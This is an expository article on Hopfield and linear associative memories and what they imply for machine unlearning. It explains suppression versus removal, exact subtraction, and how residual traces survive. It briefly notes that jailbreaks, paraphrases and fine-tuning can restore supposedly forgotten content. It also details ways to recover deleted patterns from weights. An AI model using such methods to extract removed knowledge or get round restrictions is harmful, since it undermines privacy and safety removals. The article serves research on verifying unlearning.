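# What associative memory theory implies for removing knowledge from trained networks

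## How associative memories store things, and what unlearning claims to remove

An associative memory is a network that stores many items in one shared set of weights and recalls each of them from a partial or related cue. Researchers have studied such networks for more than half a century. For the simplest ones, they can calculate how many items fit, how damaged a cue can be before recall fails, and how changing one item affects the others. Researchers in machine unlearning, a younger field, try to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, usually because of a privacy request, a copyright dispute or a worry about dangerous knowledge. Both fields bear on whether something a model has reportedly forgotten is gone or has only become hard to reach.

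A file on a computer has an address. To delete the file, the operating system goes to that address and frees or overwrites the space, leaving neighbouring files unchanged. An associative memory instead retrieves an item by its content. The user supplies part of the item, possibly with mistakes, and the network fills in the rest. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. An associative memory should return the full reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would do so even from the misspelling "Vannier".

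### The Hopfield network

The network in Hopfield's paper became the standard model of associative memory. It has N neurons, each in one of two states, +1 or −1. (The original paper used 1 and 0, but most later work prefers the signed version because the formulas are shorter.) Every neuron connects to every other, and the weight Jᵢⱼ between neurons i and j is the same in both directions. A stored item is a pattern ξ, which is a list of N values, each +1 or −1. The Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, sets the weights:

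Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ

The weight matrix is J = (1/N) Σ ξξᵀ, summed over all the stored patterns, with zeros on the diagonal because no neuron connects to itself. Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two neurons if they have the same sign in that pattern, and subtracts 1/N if they have opposite signs.

Recall starts when someone sets the neurons to the cue. The network then updates one neuron at a time. The chosen neuron adds up the states of all the others, each multiplied by its weight, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. Hopfield showed that these updates always lead somewhere, with the help of a quantity called the energy:

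E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here s is the current state of the neurons, and the sum covers all pairs. No update can raise the energy, and the network has only finitely many states, so it must eventually stop at a state where no single flip would lower the energy. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares the process to a ball rolling downhill until it rests in a valley.

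The Hebbian rule puts valleys at the stored patterns. The overlap between the current state and a pattern, m = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ sᵢ, is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an unrelated state. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) shows that the energy equals −(N/2) Σ m² apart from a constant, so a state that closely matches a stored pattern has low energy. In the paper's worked example, a network of 400 neurons stores 18 random patterns and is given one of them with 28% of its values flipped, which leaves an overlap of 0.44. After a few rounds of updates, the overlap is 1 and the network has recovered the pattern exactly.

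The proof guarantees only that the network stops changing. The state it stops in may be the wrong stored pattern, or may match no stored pattern.

### The linear associator

An older and simpler design stores pairs. Each pair consists of a key k, the vector that cues an item, and a value v, the vector that the network should return for it. The linear associator adds up one matrix for each pair:

W = Σ v kᵀ

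Given a query q, the network returns Wq = Σ (k·q) v, the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how closely its key resembles the query. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which treats a layer of an image generator as this type of memory, notes that each key retrieves exactly its own value if the keys are at right angles to one another and have length one. If the keys overlap, the output mixes their values. Teuvo Kohonen's remedy was to choose the W that minimises the total squared error over all the key-value pairs.

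A linear associator has no thresholds, so it fails differently from a Hopfield network. Hopfield illustrates this with a query made of 60% of one stimulus and 40% of another. The linear network returns a 60–40 blend of the two answers, which is generally meaningless, while the Hopfield network will most likely settle on the better match.

The linear version matters here because trained networks consist largely of matrices. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, review a theorem about linear layers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The final weights of such a layer exactly equal its starting weights plus a sum of products, one for each training step, of an input and an error signal. That is a linear associator with the inputs as keys and the errors as values. Gershman and colleagues conclude that such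 layers retain information about every training input, even when access to it is lost. But the layer holds only the total, and one update can cancel another, so a given item may not be recoverable. Whether large language models store facts in key-value form is a separate empirical question.

### Load, basins and distributed storage

Each additional pattern stored in a Hopfield network slightly disturbs the recall of the others, an effect known as crosstalk. The load is the number of stored patterns divided by the number of neurons, and above a certain load crosstalk prevents reliable recall. Hopfield's simulations put this limit at about 0.15. With 100 neurons, 5 patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half drifted to states with fewer than five wrong neurons, and the rest drifted to quite different states. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later calculated the limit with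 methods from statistical physics. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) gives their result as 0.1379 and a later refinement as 0.1382. The limit is called the critical load and is usually given as 0.138. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) describes a "blackout catastrophe" above this load, in which the network can no longer recall any of its patterns.

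The 0.138 limit applies when a small share of wrong neurons is acceptable. Perfect recall holds only up to roughly N/(2 log N) patterns, which for 1,000 neurons means about 72 instead of 138. The limit also assumes Hebbian weights, a very large network, and patterns that are random and independent, which real data rarely are. Dehghani points out that other learning rules can approach a load of 1, and networks with more sharply curved energy functions can hold far more than that. Multiplying a language model's neuron count by 0.138 would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of its capacity.

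The basin of attraction of a pattern is the set of starting states from which the network ends up recalling it. Hopfield measured this in a network with 30 neurons and 5 patterns. When the cue differed from the nearest pattern in five places or fewer, the network reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. The rate then fell smoothly, to about 20% at a distance of twelve. A basin's size depends on the update rule and on the other patterns in the network. *Neural Networks* describes how unwanted stable states, which form when patterns combine, narrow the basins. If one cue fails after unlearning, that shows only that the cue lies outside the basin, and another cue may still recall the pattern perfectly.

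In distributed storage, each item is spread over many weights, and each weight helps store many items. A Hopfield network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 separate weights, and storing one pattern changes every one of them by one thousandth, up or down. A single weight reflects only how often two neurons agreed across all the stored patterns, so no weight holds a readable copy of anything, as Dehghani puts it. The network also still works when its weights are coarsely altered. Hopfield replaced every weight in a 100-neuron network by its sign, discarding its size, and the network made about as many errors with 9 patterns as the unaltered version made with 12. An edit that changes only some of the weights may therefore leave most of an item in place.

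### What unlearning means

Much of the early interest in machine unlearning came from data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and many researchers take this to include models trained on the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this reading is still debated. They also explain that removing data from a model is harder than removing it from a database, because nobody can locate a single training example among the parameters and delete it. A developer can instead remove the example from the training data and train a new model from scratch. This new model is the retrained reference, and the field defines unlearning by comparison with it.

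Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define unlearning formally in *Position*. The full training data D is split into a forget set F, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set R, which is everything else. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so training on R gives a probability distribution over possible models. An unlearning procedure starts from a model trained on all of D. It is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained on R alone, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. For a Hopfield network, the model trained on R is easy to write down, since it is the Hebbian sum over the remaining patterns. For a large language model, training on R can take an impractical amount of computation, which is why people look for shortcuts.

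The definition leaves open how to measure the distance. Researchers might compare the models' weights or their behaviour on a set of prompts. Two models can give the same answers to those prompts and still have very different weights.

### Suppression and removal

Unlearning methods can either remove information from a model's weights or suppress it, which means stopping the model from producing it while it stays in the weights. Filtering out answers about a person is suppression, and so is training a model to reply "I don't know". Other methods, such as gradient ascent, are harder to classify. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set to make the model less likely to produce that content. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a method intended for removal, but also reviews findings that many such methods may in practice work like suppression.

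Researchers therefore use the word "unlearning" differently. Bogen and colleagues use it for both goals, following the research literature, but argue that people should stop treating the two as interchangeable. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for deletion of a specified dataset. This stricter usage makes a claim of removal easier to check because it specifies what to compare the result with.

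*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of a model's answers cannot, in general, tell suppression from removal. Any model that gives the desired answers can be enlarged by adding all the original model's internal features to its hidden layer and connecting them to the output with weights of zero. This doesn't change the model's answer to any input, so any score based on outputs stays the same. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden layer, can recover everything from the enlarged model that it could recover from the original.

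This is a constructed case, so it does not show that real unlearning methods leave such remains. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 methods on image classifiers by finding features specific to the forgotten class in the middle layers and amplifying them while the model ran. For most of the methods, this restored much of the information they were supposed to remove. Such tests can also overstate how much information remains, because it is easy to raise an output regardless of the input. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test, which requires a recovered detector to respond to inputs that contain the feature and not to inputs that lack it.

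Suppressed content may return by three routes:

- Other prompts. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which paraphrases, questions in other languages or jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) recovered supposedly forgotten content. In the language of associative memory, the test question failed but another cue still worked. The comparison is loose, since a language model does not settle into an energy minimum when it reads a prompt.
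- Retraining on part of the forgotten material. This is the basis of the relearning test, in which a researcher fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the forgotten content returns, and how fast. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, fine-tuned image classifiers on a small part of the forget set and counted the passes through the data needed to regain 90% accuracy on the forgotten class.
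- Fine-tuning on other data. Here nobody tries to teach the forgotten material again, but the weights still move, and the change may undo whatever held the content back. Yoon and colleagues report that small amounts of further fine-tuning can expose supposedly forgotten information. So can quantization, which only stores the weights at lower precision.

### Why the target is not zero

A model that has forgotten a subject may still answer some questions about it correctly, without having learned the answers from the forget set. Guessing scores 25% on average on a multiple-choice test with four options. A model may also work an answer out from related material. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and trains a new model, which might still produce something that looks like Spiderman.

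Associative memory theory has a similar case. Stojnic studies Hopfield networks that store several noisy copies of a pattern but not the clean original. Below a certain load, the network can still recall a close match to the original. If someone asked for one copy to be deleted, a network built from the other copies could still return nearly the same pattern, and that should not count as a failure to delete.

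Minimizing an attack score can even move a model away from the retrained reference. Yong and colleagues removed one class of images from a classifier and ran a membership inference attack, which tries to work out whether particular items were in the training data. The attack score was 81.1% for the original model, 26.3% for a model retrained without the class, and 4.2% for a model treated with an unlearning method called Amnesiac. Because unlearning is meant to match retraining, Amnesiac's lower score is an overshoot. The Amnesiac model's internal representation of the forgotten images also differed greatly from that of retrained models, with a similarity of 0.087, compared with 0.800 for another model retrained without the class.

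Two retrained models never match perfectly, so a fair comparison needs more than one. Yong and colleagues trained ten with different random seeds and tested whether an unlearned model fell outside their normal variation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also use a small band of retrained models. They take probe scores far above the band to mean that unlearning hid the data, and scores far below it to mean that unlearning erased more than retraining would. Relearning tests need the same comparison, because a model that has never seen the forget set will also learn from it. Fast recovery is evidence of leftover information only if the unlearned model relearns the forget set faster than retrained models learn it.

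*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that the reference depends on one particular training recipe, and that the retained data may contain information related to the forget set. The second problem matters more for safety. If a developer deletes a set of papers on dangerous chemistry and the remaining data teach much of the same chemistry, even perfect unlearning will leave that knowledge in the model. Matching the reference shows that the influence of those papers is gone, which may be enough for a privacy request, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

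## Subtracting one pattern from a Hopfield network

In a Hopfield network with Hebbian weights, deleting an item takes one subtraction. The weight matrix is a sum with one term for each stored pattern, so anyone who has the pattern ξ can compute its term and take it out:

J′ = J − (1/N) ξξᵀ

Subtracting ξ's contribution leaves the sum over the other patterns, with the diagonal still at zero. This is exactly the matrix the Hebbian rule would have produced if the network had never stored ξ. Because Hebbian storage is deterministic and does not depend on the order of the patterns, retraining without ξ always produces this same matrix.

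This is exact unlearning, because the edited network is identical to one that never stored ξ. No cue, probe or further training can recover more about ξ from the edited network than from the other. The subtraction also removes the reversed pattern −ξ, which a Hopfield network always stores along with ξ, and any false memories that ξ helped to create. Some recent systems, including the one in *Kathleen Remembers* (2026), delete facts by the same arithmetic.

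The guarantee covers only the new weights. Someone who kept a copy of the old weights can subtract the new matrix from the old one to get ξξᵀ/N, and the signs in any row of this difference give either ξ or −ξ.

### Signal and crosstalk

To see why recall fails after the subtraction, set the neurons to ξ and look at the input to one of them, neuron i. Before the deletion, this input has two parts:

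hᵢ = ξᵢ + crosstalk

The first part, the signal, comes from the term for ξ itself and pushes the neuron towards its correct value with a strength of almost exactly 1. The second part, the crosstalk, comes from the other P − 1 patterns. It is a sum of about P × N contributions, each equally likely to be +1/N or −1/N if the patterns are random. A sum of n independent steps of size 1/N has a standard deviation of √n/N, so the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √(PN)/N = √(P/N), the square root of the load. The neuron keeps its correct value unless the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1.

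Subtracting the pattern ξ removes the signal and leaves the crosstalk. The remaining weights do not depend on ξ, so a neuron's input now has the same sign as the neuron's value in ξ only half the time, as it would for any random state.

In a network of 1,000 neurons with 50 random patterns, the load is 0.05 and the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.224. (The figures for this network, here and below, are calculated from the formulas, not taken from a published experiment.) Before the subtraction, a neuron flips away from ξ only if the crosstalk exceeds about 4.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about four times in a million. The probability that all 1,000 neurons hold their values is therefore about 99.6%. After the subtraction, about 500 of them flip if they all update at once. The energy of ξ rises from about −500 to about 0. Random states in this network have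 energies within about 5 of zero, so ξ no longer sits in an energy valley.

The other 49 patterns benefit slightly, because their crosstalk falls from 0.224 to 0.221. The benefit can be much larger in an overloaded network. A network of 1,000 neurons storing 200 patterns has a load of 0.2 and cannot recall any of them. Subtracting 100 patterns leaves the same weights as storing only the other 100, at a load of 0.1, and the network can recall those again. Their terms were already in the weight sum when recall failed, so the failure did not show that they had been removed.

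### Subtracting an imperfect copy

The subtraction needs the exact pattern, which the person deleting it may not have. Suppose they have a copy η whose overlap with ξ is m, and they subtract (1/N)ηηᵀ instead. The input to neuron i, with the network set to ξ, becomes

hᵢ = ξᵢ − m ηᵢ + crosstalk

The remaining signal averages 1 − m² over the neurons. With an overlap of m = 0.8, 10% of the values in the copy are wrong and the average signal is 0.36. The signal is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 at neurons where the copy is right, and crosstalk of 0.224 often overcomes it. Where the copy is wrong, subtracting it strengthens the correct value, raising the signal to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The table gives the results for the 1,000-neuron network.

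| Overlap of copy with ξ | Wrong values in copy | Signal left | Neurons that flip on first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 0.10 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 0.19 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 0.36 | 17% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.64 | 3% |

Because 17% of the neurons flip at once in the first update, the network may well move away from ξ in later updates, and ξ would then appear to have been removed in a recall test. But the energy of ξ is still about −180, far outside the range for random states, so anyone who suspects that the network once stored ξ can confirm it by computing that energy.

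A better method is to let the network correct the copy before subtracting it. At this load, a cue with an overlap of 0.8 should lie well inside the basin of attraction, since Dehghani's network recovered a pattern from an overlap of 0.44 at a similar load. The network settles on ξ, or a state very close to it, and the user subtracts that state.

Camilli and Mézard (2022), in *Matrix factorization with neural networks*, use this idea to read out an entire memory. They start from a noisy version of the weight matrix, without cues. In a procedure they call decimation, they search for a low-energy state, subtract its term at full strength to erase it, and search again on what is left. Each retrieved pattern is slightly wrong, so each subtraction leaves some noise, in an amount that depends on 1 − m². Each subtraction also reduces the crosstalk, and in every case they studied, this reduction outweighed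 the noise. At a load of 0.03, the calculated overlap between retrieved and true patterns rose from 0.9971 at the first step to 0.9996 at the last, and simulations with 1,300 neurons agreed. By the formula above, even the first subtraction leaves a signal of only 0.006.

Decimation also lets someone who has the weights extract stored patterns without knowing any part of them. The number of restarts needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but the search worked on networks of about 1,500 to 2,200 neurons. *The Decimation Scheme for Symmetric Matrix Factorization* (Camilli and Mézard, 2023) extends the analysis to other kinds of patterns and reports that a second pass in reverse order improves the patterns found early on, when crosstalk was still high.

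Repeated storage causes a simpler kind of incomplete deletion. *Weighted Patterns as a Tool for Improving the Hopfield Model* (2012) gives each pattern a weight in the sum proportional to how often it was stored. If a network has stored a pattern five times, subtracting it once leaves four copies in the sum, so the person deleting it needs to know the count as well as the pattern.

### Subtracting too much

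Someone worried about leaving traces might subtract the pattern twice, which makes the signal −1. If all the neurons update at once from ξ, almost every one flips. The energy of ξ is about +500, so the pattern is at a high point in the energy landscape and the network will never settle there. By any test of recall, this deletion looks more thorough than the exact one.

The subtraction does change the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A Hebbian matrix with its diagonal kept has no negative eigenvalues, because it is a sum of terms ξξᵀ with positive coefficients. Subtracting ξ twice creates exactly one negative eigenvalue. Applied to this case, a formula in *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives its value as −1 plus half the load,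 or about −0.975. Setting the diagonal to zero lowers every eigenvalue by about 0.05, so this one ends up near −1.02 and the lowest of the others near −0.05.

The isolated eigenvalue's eigenvector points almost exactly along ξ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) proved the general result in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*. They showed that a low-rank change to a large random matrix produces an isolated eigenvalue if the change is strong enough, and that the matching eigenvector then lines up with the change. In the 1,000-neuron example, the cosine between the eigenvector and ξ is about 0.99, and the signs of the eigenvector's entries give all 1,000 values of ξ, or all of them reversed. An observer needs only the edited weights and standard software to recover ξ. Even subtracting 110% of the pattern would expose it.

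Subtracting an imperfect copy η leaves a similar mark, because it removes too much in some directions and too little in others. With an overlap of 0.8, the edited matrix has an isolated eigenvalue near −0.6. The signs of its eigenvector match η, and its entries are about three times as large at the 100 neurons where η is wrong. Flipping the signs at those neurons gives ξ. The whole pattern can therefore still be read from the weights, even if the network can no longer recall it.

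Yong and colleagues' Amnesiac model also overshot the retrained reference, and the Hopfield case shows why this can be a problem. The weights of a network that never stored ξ have no special direction for it, positive or negative, and deleting too much of ξ creates one.

### When the weights are fitted to reduce error

Exact deletion works because each term in the Hebbian sum depends on only one pattern. Most trained networks lack this property because training adjusts the weights to reduce error on all the data together.

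Let the keys k₁ and k₂ have length one and cosine c, and let the values be v₁ and v₂. The plain linear associator, v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ, answers k₁ with v₁ + cv₂. A matrix fitted exactly avoids this mixing by using adjusted keys:

W = v₁d₁ᵀ + v₂d₂ᵀ, where d₁ = (k₁ − ck₂)/(1 − c²) and d₂ = (k₂ − ck₁)/(1 − c²)

The adjusted key d₁ has inner product 1 with k₁ and 0 with k₂, while d₂ has inner product 0 with k₁ and 1 with k₂, so the network recalls both values correctly. But each adjusted key depends on both original keys, so dropping the first term leaves v₂d₂ᵀ, which still depends on k₁.

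For example, let k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and k₂ = (1, 0), so c = 0.6, and let the values be 10 and 5. Each matrix is then a single row of two weights.

| Matrix | Weights | Answer to k₁ | Answer to k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to both pairs | (5, 8.75) | 10 | 5 |
| First term dropped | (5, −3.75) | 0 | 5 |
| Retrained on second pair only | (5, 0) | 3 | 5 |

After the deletion, the edited matrix returns zero for k₁. The retrained reference returns 3, or c times the other value, because k₁ resembles k₂ and the network generalises from one to the other. Treating an output of zero as success would therefore favour the wrong matrix. The edited matrix no longer stores the value 10, but it still reveals the forgotten key, because (0.6, 0.8) and its negative are the only keys of length one for which it returns zero.

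All three matrices answer k₂ correctly, as would any row of the form (5, x), so accuracy on the retained data cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity arises whenever a model has more weights than its data can determine. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) deals with it by defining the exact solution as the simplest model that fits the retained data as well as possible. If "simplest" means having the smallest weights, the solution here is (5, 0).

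One way to reach that solution is to change the label of the forgotten item and retrain. Yang, He and colleagues (2024) proved in *MUSO* that this can produce exact unlearning in linear models with more weights than data. In the example, the new label for k₁ has to be 3. Training the matrix to answer 0 would give (5, −3.75), the same result as dropping the term. The correct label depends on the retained data, so the forgotten item alone doesn't determine it. For nonlinear networks, Yang and colleagues propose a procedure that alternates between choosing labels and updating the model.

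Unlike the fitted matrix, the plain associator recalls poorly but allows exact deletion. Its weights in this example are (11, 8), and it answers k₁ with 13 and k₂ with 11, both badly wrong. Subtracting 10k₁ᵀ still removes the first association exactly, leaving (5, 0). The fitted matrix recalls perfectly because the two associations compensate for each other, and that compensation prevents simple subtraction from deleting one cleanly.

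This also limits what follows from the theorem that Gershman and colleagues review. The weights of a linear layer are a sum over training steps, but the error signal at each step depends on what the network had already learned. Removing the updates that one item caused would therefore leave later updates that the item had influenced. Subtraction can also fail in the Hebbian case if the weights are capped. If a weight is already at its maximum, storing another pattern may leave it unchanged, and subtracting that pattern later would then make the weight too low.

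Hopfield networks can also be fitted with the pseudo-inverse rule, which corrects each pattern's contribution for its overlaps with all the others and can store far more patterns than the Hebbian rule. Subtracting ξξᵀ/N from the fitted weights reduces the response to ξ to zero, whereas a network fitted to only the remaining patterns would still respond with the part of ξ that can be built by combining those patterns. This part is small for random patterns, roughly equal to the load, but it can be large for patterns that resemble one another, as most real data do.

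### Unlearning in the older sense

In this field, "unlearning" first referred to a procedure that improves memory, which Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer described in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983). The paper appeared alongside Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison's hypothesis that dream sleep removes unwanted connections in the brain, but Hopfield and his colleagues had developed their model independently.

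They addressed the problem that a Hopfield network also settles into states nobody stored. In their example, a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may also produce "Walter, grey". The first two memories agree on the name but cancel each other on the colour, so the third determines the colour. The resulting state is stable and looks plausible, but it is false.

The procedure repeatedly starts the network in a random state, lets it settle, and subtracts a small multiple ε of the final state's term, without checking whether that state is a true memory. Hopfield and colleagues tested this on a network of 32 neurons storing five memories. Before unlearning, random starts reached the most accessible memory about three times as often as the least accessible one. After repeated unlearning with ε = 0.01, the ratio was 1.4, and the network ended in false memories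 less often. Deep valleys tend to be wide, so random starts reach them more often and the procedure raises them more. False memories are affected most because they are typically less stable than true ones. Hopfield and colleagues warned that too much unlearning would eventually destroy the stored memories.

Decimation differs from Hopfield's procedure mainly in strength and target. Camilli and Mézard subtract a retrieved pattern at full strength to erase it, while Hopfield subtracts whatever state the network settles into, at a hundredth of that strength.

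An early follow-up, *Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories*, reported that weakening false memories also lets the network store more true ones. Two papers from 2026 measure how this gain depends on the amount of unlearning. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) studies a version that doesn't require the network to settle repeatedly. It takes the average correlations between neurons when the network is too noisy to recall anything, and subtracts ε times these correlations from the weights. A second setting, γ, controls how strongly the weights influence the noisy neurons.

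With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the estimated critical load is 0.272, about twice the usual 0.14. The best settings reach about 0.4, but they occupy a narrow crescent when capacity is plotted against ε and γ, so a small change in either can lose much of the gain. These calculations are approximate, and Takeuchi and colleagues expect that a fuller treatment could shift the results. They also reproduce an older estimate, which explains the gain by showing that unlearning weakens the signal from the true memories but weakens the interference, or crosstalk, more. With ε = 0.5, γ = 0.4 and a load of 0.05, the signal falls from 1 to 0.67 and the crosstalk from 0.224 to about 0.10.

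*Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi, 2026) simulates the original procedure, which it calls dreaming. Each step subtracts a hundredth of what storing a pattern adds to the weights. Below the usual critical load, dreaming makes no difference at first, but too much of it erases everything. With the right amount of dreaming, the critical load rises from 0.138 to roughly 0.86 if 2% of the neurons may be wrong, and to about 0.59 if recall must be perfect. Capping the weights greatly reduces capacity, and dreaming helps in that case too. At a load of 0.4, it raised the number of recallable patterns per neuron from 0.043 to 0.139.

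The runs that began above a load of 0.138 are the most useful for judging claims of removal. Above that load the network could recall none of its patterns, but dreaming brought many of them back. The procedure used only random starting states and the network's own weights, without the original patterns or any cues resembling them. The weights therefore still held recoverable information about the patterns after recall had failed completely.

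Dreaming also changes how a pattern must be deleted later. In *Dreaming neural networks*, Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018) studied a rule that weakens false memories and reinforces true ones at the same time. The weights are Hebbian when the length of sleep, t, is 0, and approach those of the pseudo-inverse rule as t grows. The critical load rises from 0.138 to about 0.4 at t = 1 and 0.8 at t = 5, towards a theoretical limit of 1. Since the weights after sleep depend on all the patterns jointly, subtracting ξξᵀ/N no longer gives the network that never stored ξ. Getting that network requires deleting ξ before sleep or restarting the sleep from the remaining patterns.

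Sleep can even undo an incomplete deletion. The rule turns each eigenvalue λ of the Hebbian matrix, with its diagonal kept, into (1 + t)λ/(1 + tλ), where t is the length of sleep. Suppose someone subtracts 64% of a pattern that is orthogonal to all the others. Its eigenvalue is then 0.36, while intact patterns have 1. After sleep of length 5, the intact patterns are still at 1 and the partly deleted one has risen to 0.77. With longer sleep it approaches 1, however little of the pattern was left. A pattern subtracted exactly has an eigenvalue of 0 and stays there.

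## Overwriting old memories by storing new ones

Storing new memories in an ordinary Hopfield network does not remove old ones, because every pattern's term stays in the weights even after overloading has made recall fail. A developer who cannot subtract an item from such a network therefore cannot remove it by training on other material instead.

### Weights with a limit

In 1986 the physicist Giorgio Parisi proposed a change that makes a Hopfield network forget gradually: no weight may grow beyond a bound A, in either direction. Lepre (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, writes the rule for storing one more pattern as

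Jᵢⱼ ← clip(Jᵢⱼ + ξᵢξⱼ/√N)

where "clip" leaves any value between −A and A alone and replaces a value outside that range with the nearer bound. The steps have size 1/√N instead of the Hebbian 1/N, so that a bound of ordinary size, such as 0.35, matters in a network of any size. With 1,000 neurons and A = 0.35, a weight can be at most 11 steps from zero.

Each random pattern moves a weight one step up or down, unless that step would take the weight past its upper or lower limit, in which case it stays where it is. Once the network has stored many more than A²N patterns (about 120 in this example), the weight is equally likely to have any value within those limits.

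Clipping destroys information, but the plain Hebbian rule never does. Suppose storing ξ raises a weight by one step. If ξ had lowered it instead, the weight would now be two steps lower. Every later pattern moves these two possible weights equally, so they stay two steps apart until one of them is at a limit and a pattern pushes it outwards. That one stays put while the other moves a step closer. After this has happened twice, the two are equal and remain equal whatever the network stores next. Even someone who knew every later pattern could then not tell from the weight whether ξ had raised or lowered it.

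For a pattern that the network stored xN patterns ago, Lepre gives the average contribution that remains, relative to a new pattern:

Λ(x) = (8/π²) Σ (1/n²) exp(−n²π²x/8A²), summed over odd n

This is also the probability that a random walk starting anywhere in the corridor has touched neither wall after xN steps. In a large network, a weight that reaches a wall soon gets pushed against it again, so Λ is effectively the share of weights that still carry the pattern's full mark, while the rest carry none of it. With A = 0.35, Λ drops initially and then halves with every further 0.07N patterns.

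### Why the oldest patterns fail first

When the network is in the state ξ, the input to a neuron again consists of a signal and crosstalk. The signal is now Λ times the neuron's correct value. The crosstalk has a standard deviation of A/√3, or 0.20 for A = 0.35, for every pattern, regardless of age. Lepre concludes that old memories are lost because their signal fades while the crosstalk stays constant.

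In an unbounded network, every pattern keeps a signal of 1, while the crosstalk grows with each added pattern. At the critical load the crosstalk reaches 0.37, so the signal is about 2.7 times the crosstalk. Recall fails at about the same ratio in Parisi's network with the best choice of bound, but there the patterns reach it at different times as they age. The unbounded network loses everything at once because all its patterns reach that ratio together. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) describes a 1986 analysis that explains the collapse in much the same way, by a threshold that all the stored items cross almost simultaneously.

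A network's memory horizon is the age of the oldest pattern it can still recall. A wider bound A lets each pattern last longer, because the weights take longer to reach it, but it also increases crosstalk. Lepre calculates that the best compromise is A = 0.351, which gives a horizon of 0.0405N for N neurons. A network of 1,000 neurons can then recall its latest 40 patterns, compared with about 138 for an ordinary network just below its critical load. Above A = 0.755, the network can't recall even the pattern it has just stored. If the neurons also flip at random occasionally, the horizon can shrink tenfold, but the best value of A hardly changes.

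The calculation uses a standard approximation that may be slightly inaccurate when the neurons don't flip at random. Lepre checked the calculation by training networks of up to 6,400 neurons with Parisi's rule. The measured horizons differed somewhat from the prediction at these sizes, but agreed with it when extrapolated to very large networks.

A pattern becomes harder to retrieve well before it reaches the horizon. In simulations of the same network, Marinari (*Forgetting memories and their attractiveness*, 2019) found that the basin of attraction shrinks exponentially with the pattern's age. An old pattern may therefore still be a stable state that only a nearly perfect cue can reach, and a test with rougher cues would count it as lost too early. Under a different forgetting rule, studied in *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021), a network cued with a pattern past the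 horizon settles into a more recent one.

### What remains after recall fails

At the horizon, a pattern still has 54% of its original weight. Anyone with a copy of the pattern can detect this remaining weight with the test from the previous section, which compares the pattern's energy with that of random states. The table shows values from Lepre's formula for a network of 1,000 neurons with A = 0.351. The last column shows how many standard deviations the pattern's energy is below the average for random states.

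| Patterns stored since | Weight left | Recall | Energy below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Yes | 110 |
| 40 | 55% | At the limit | 60 |
| 100 | 30% | No | 33 |
| 200 | 11% | No | 12 |
| 400 | 1.5% | No | 1.6 |

Recall fails after about 40 new patterns, but the trace takes about 400 to become indistinguishable from noise. The trace lasts even longer in a larger network. With a million neurons and the same relative age as in the last row, the energy would be about 50 standard deviations below average.

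Some of these patterns can even be recovered without a copy. In simulations by Marinari and colleagues, dreaming roughly tripled the number of patterns that a heavily loaded clipped network could recall. If the additional patterns were the next most recent ones, the oldest had retained only about a quarter of their original weight.

Some networks forget old memories without destroying them. Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, analysed a rule without clipping, in which the network shrinks all its weights by a fixed factor before it adds a new pattern. Old patterns fade until the network can no longer recall them, much as in Parisi's network. But someone who knows the later patterns can reverse the process by subtracting the latest pattern's contribution from the weights, dividing by the factor, and repeating. With exact arithmetic, this recovers the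 original weights however long ago they were overwritten, so the loss is permanent only if the weights are rounded.

Mézard and colleagues also found that a network never forgets a pattern that it stores again often enough. The interval between repetitions can be much longer than the time the network would remember a pattern stored only once. Overwriting may therefore never remove a target that keeps turning up in the new material, even occasionally. Overwriting also removes memories by age, so everything older than the target disappears with it unless someone stores the retained patterns again.

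### How much a language model can hold

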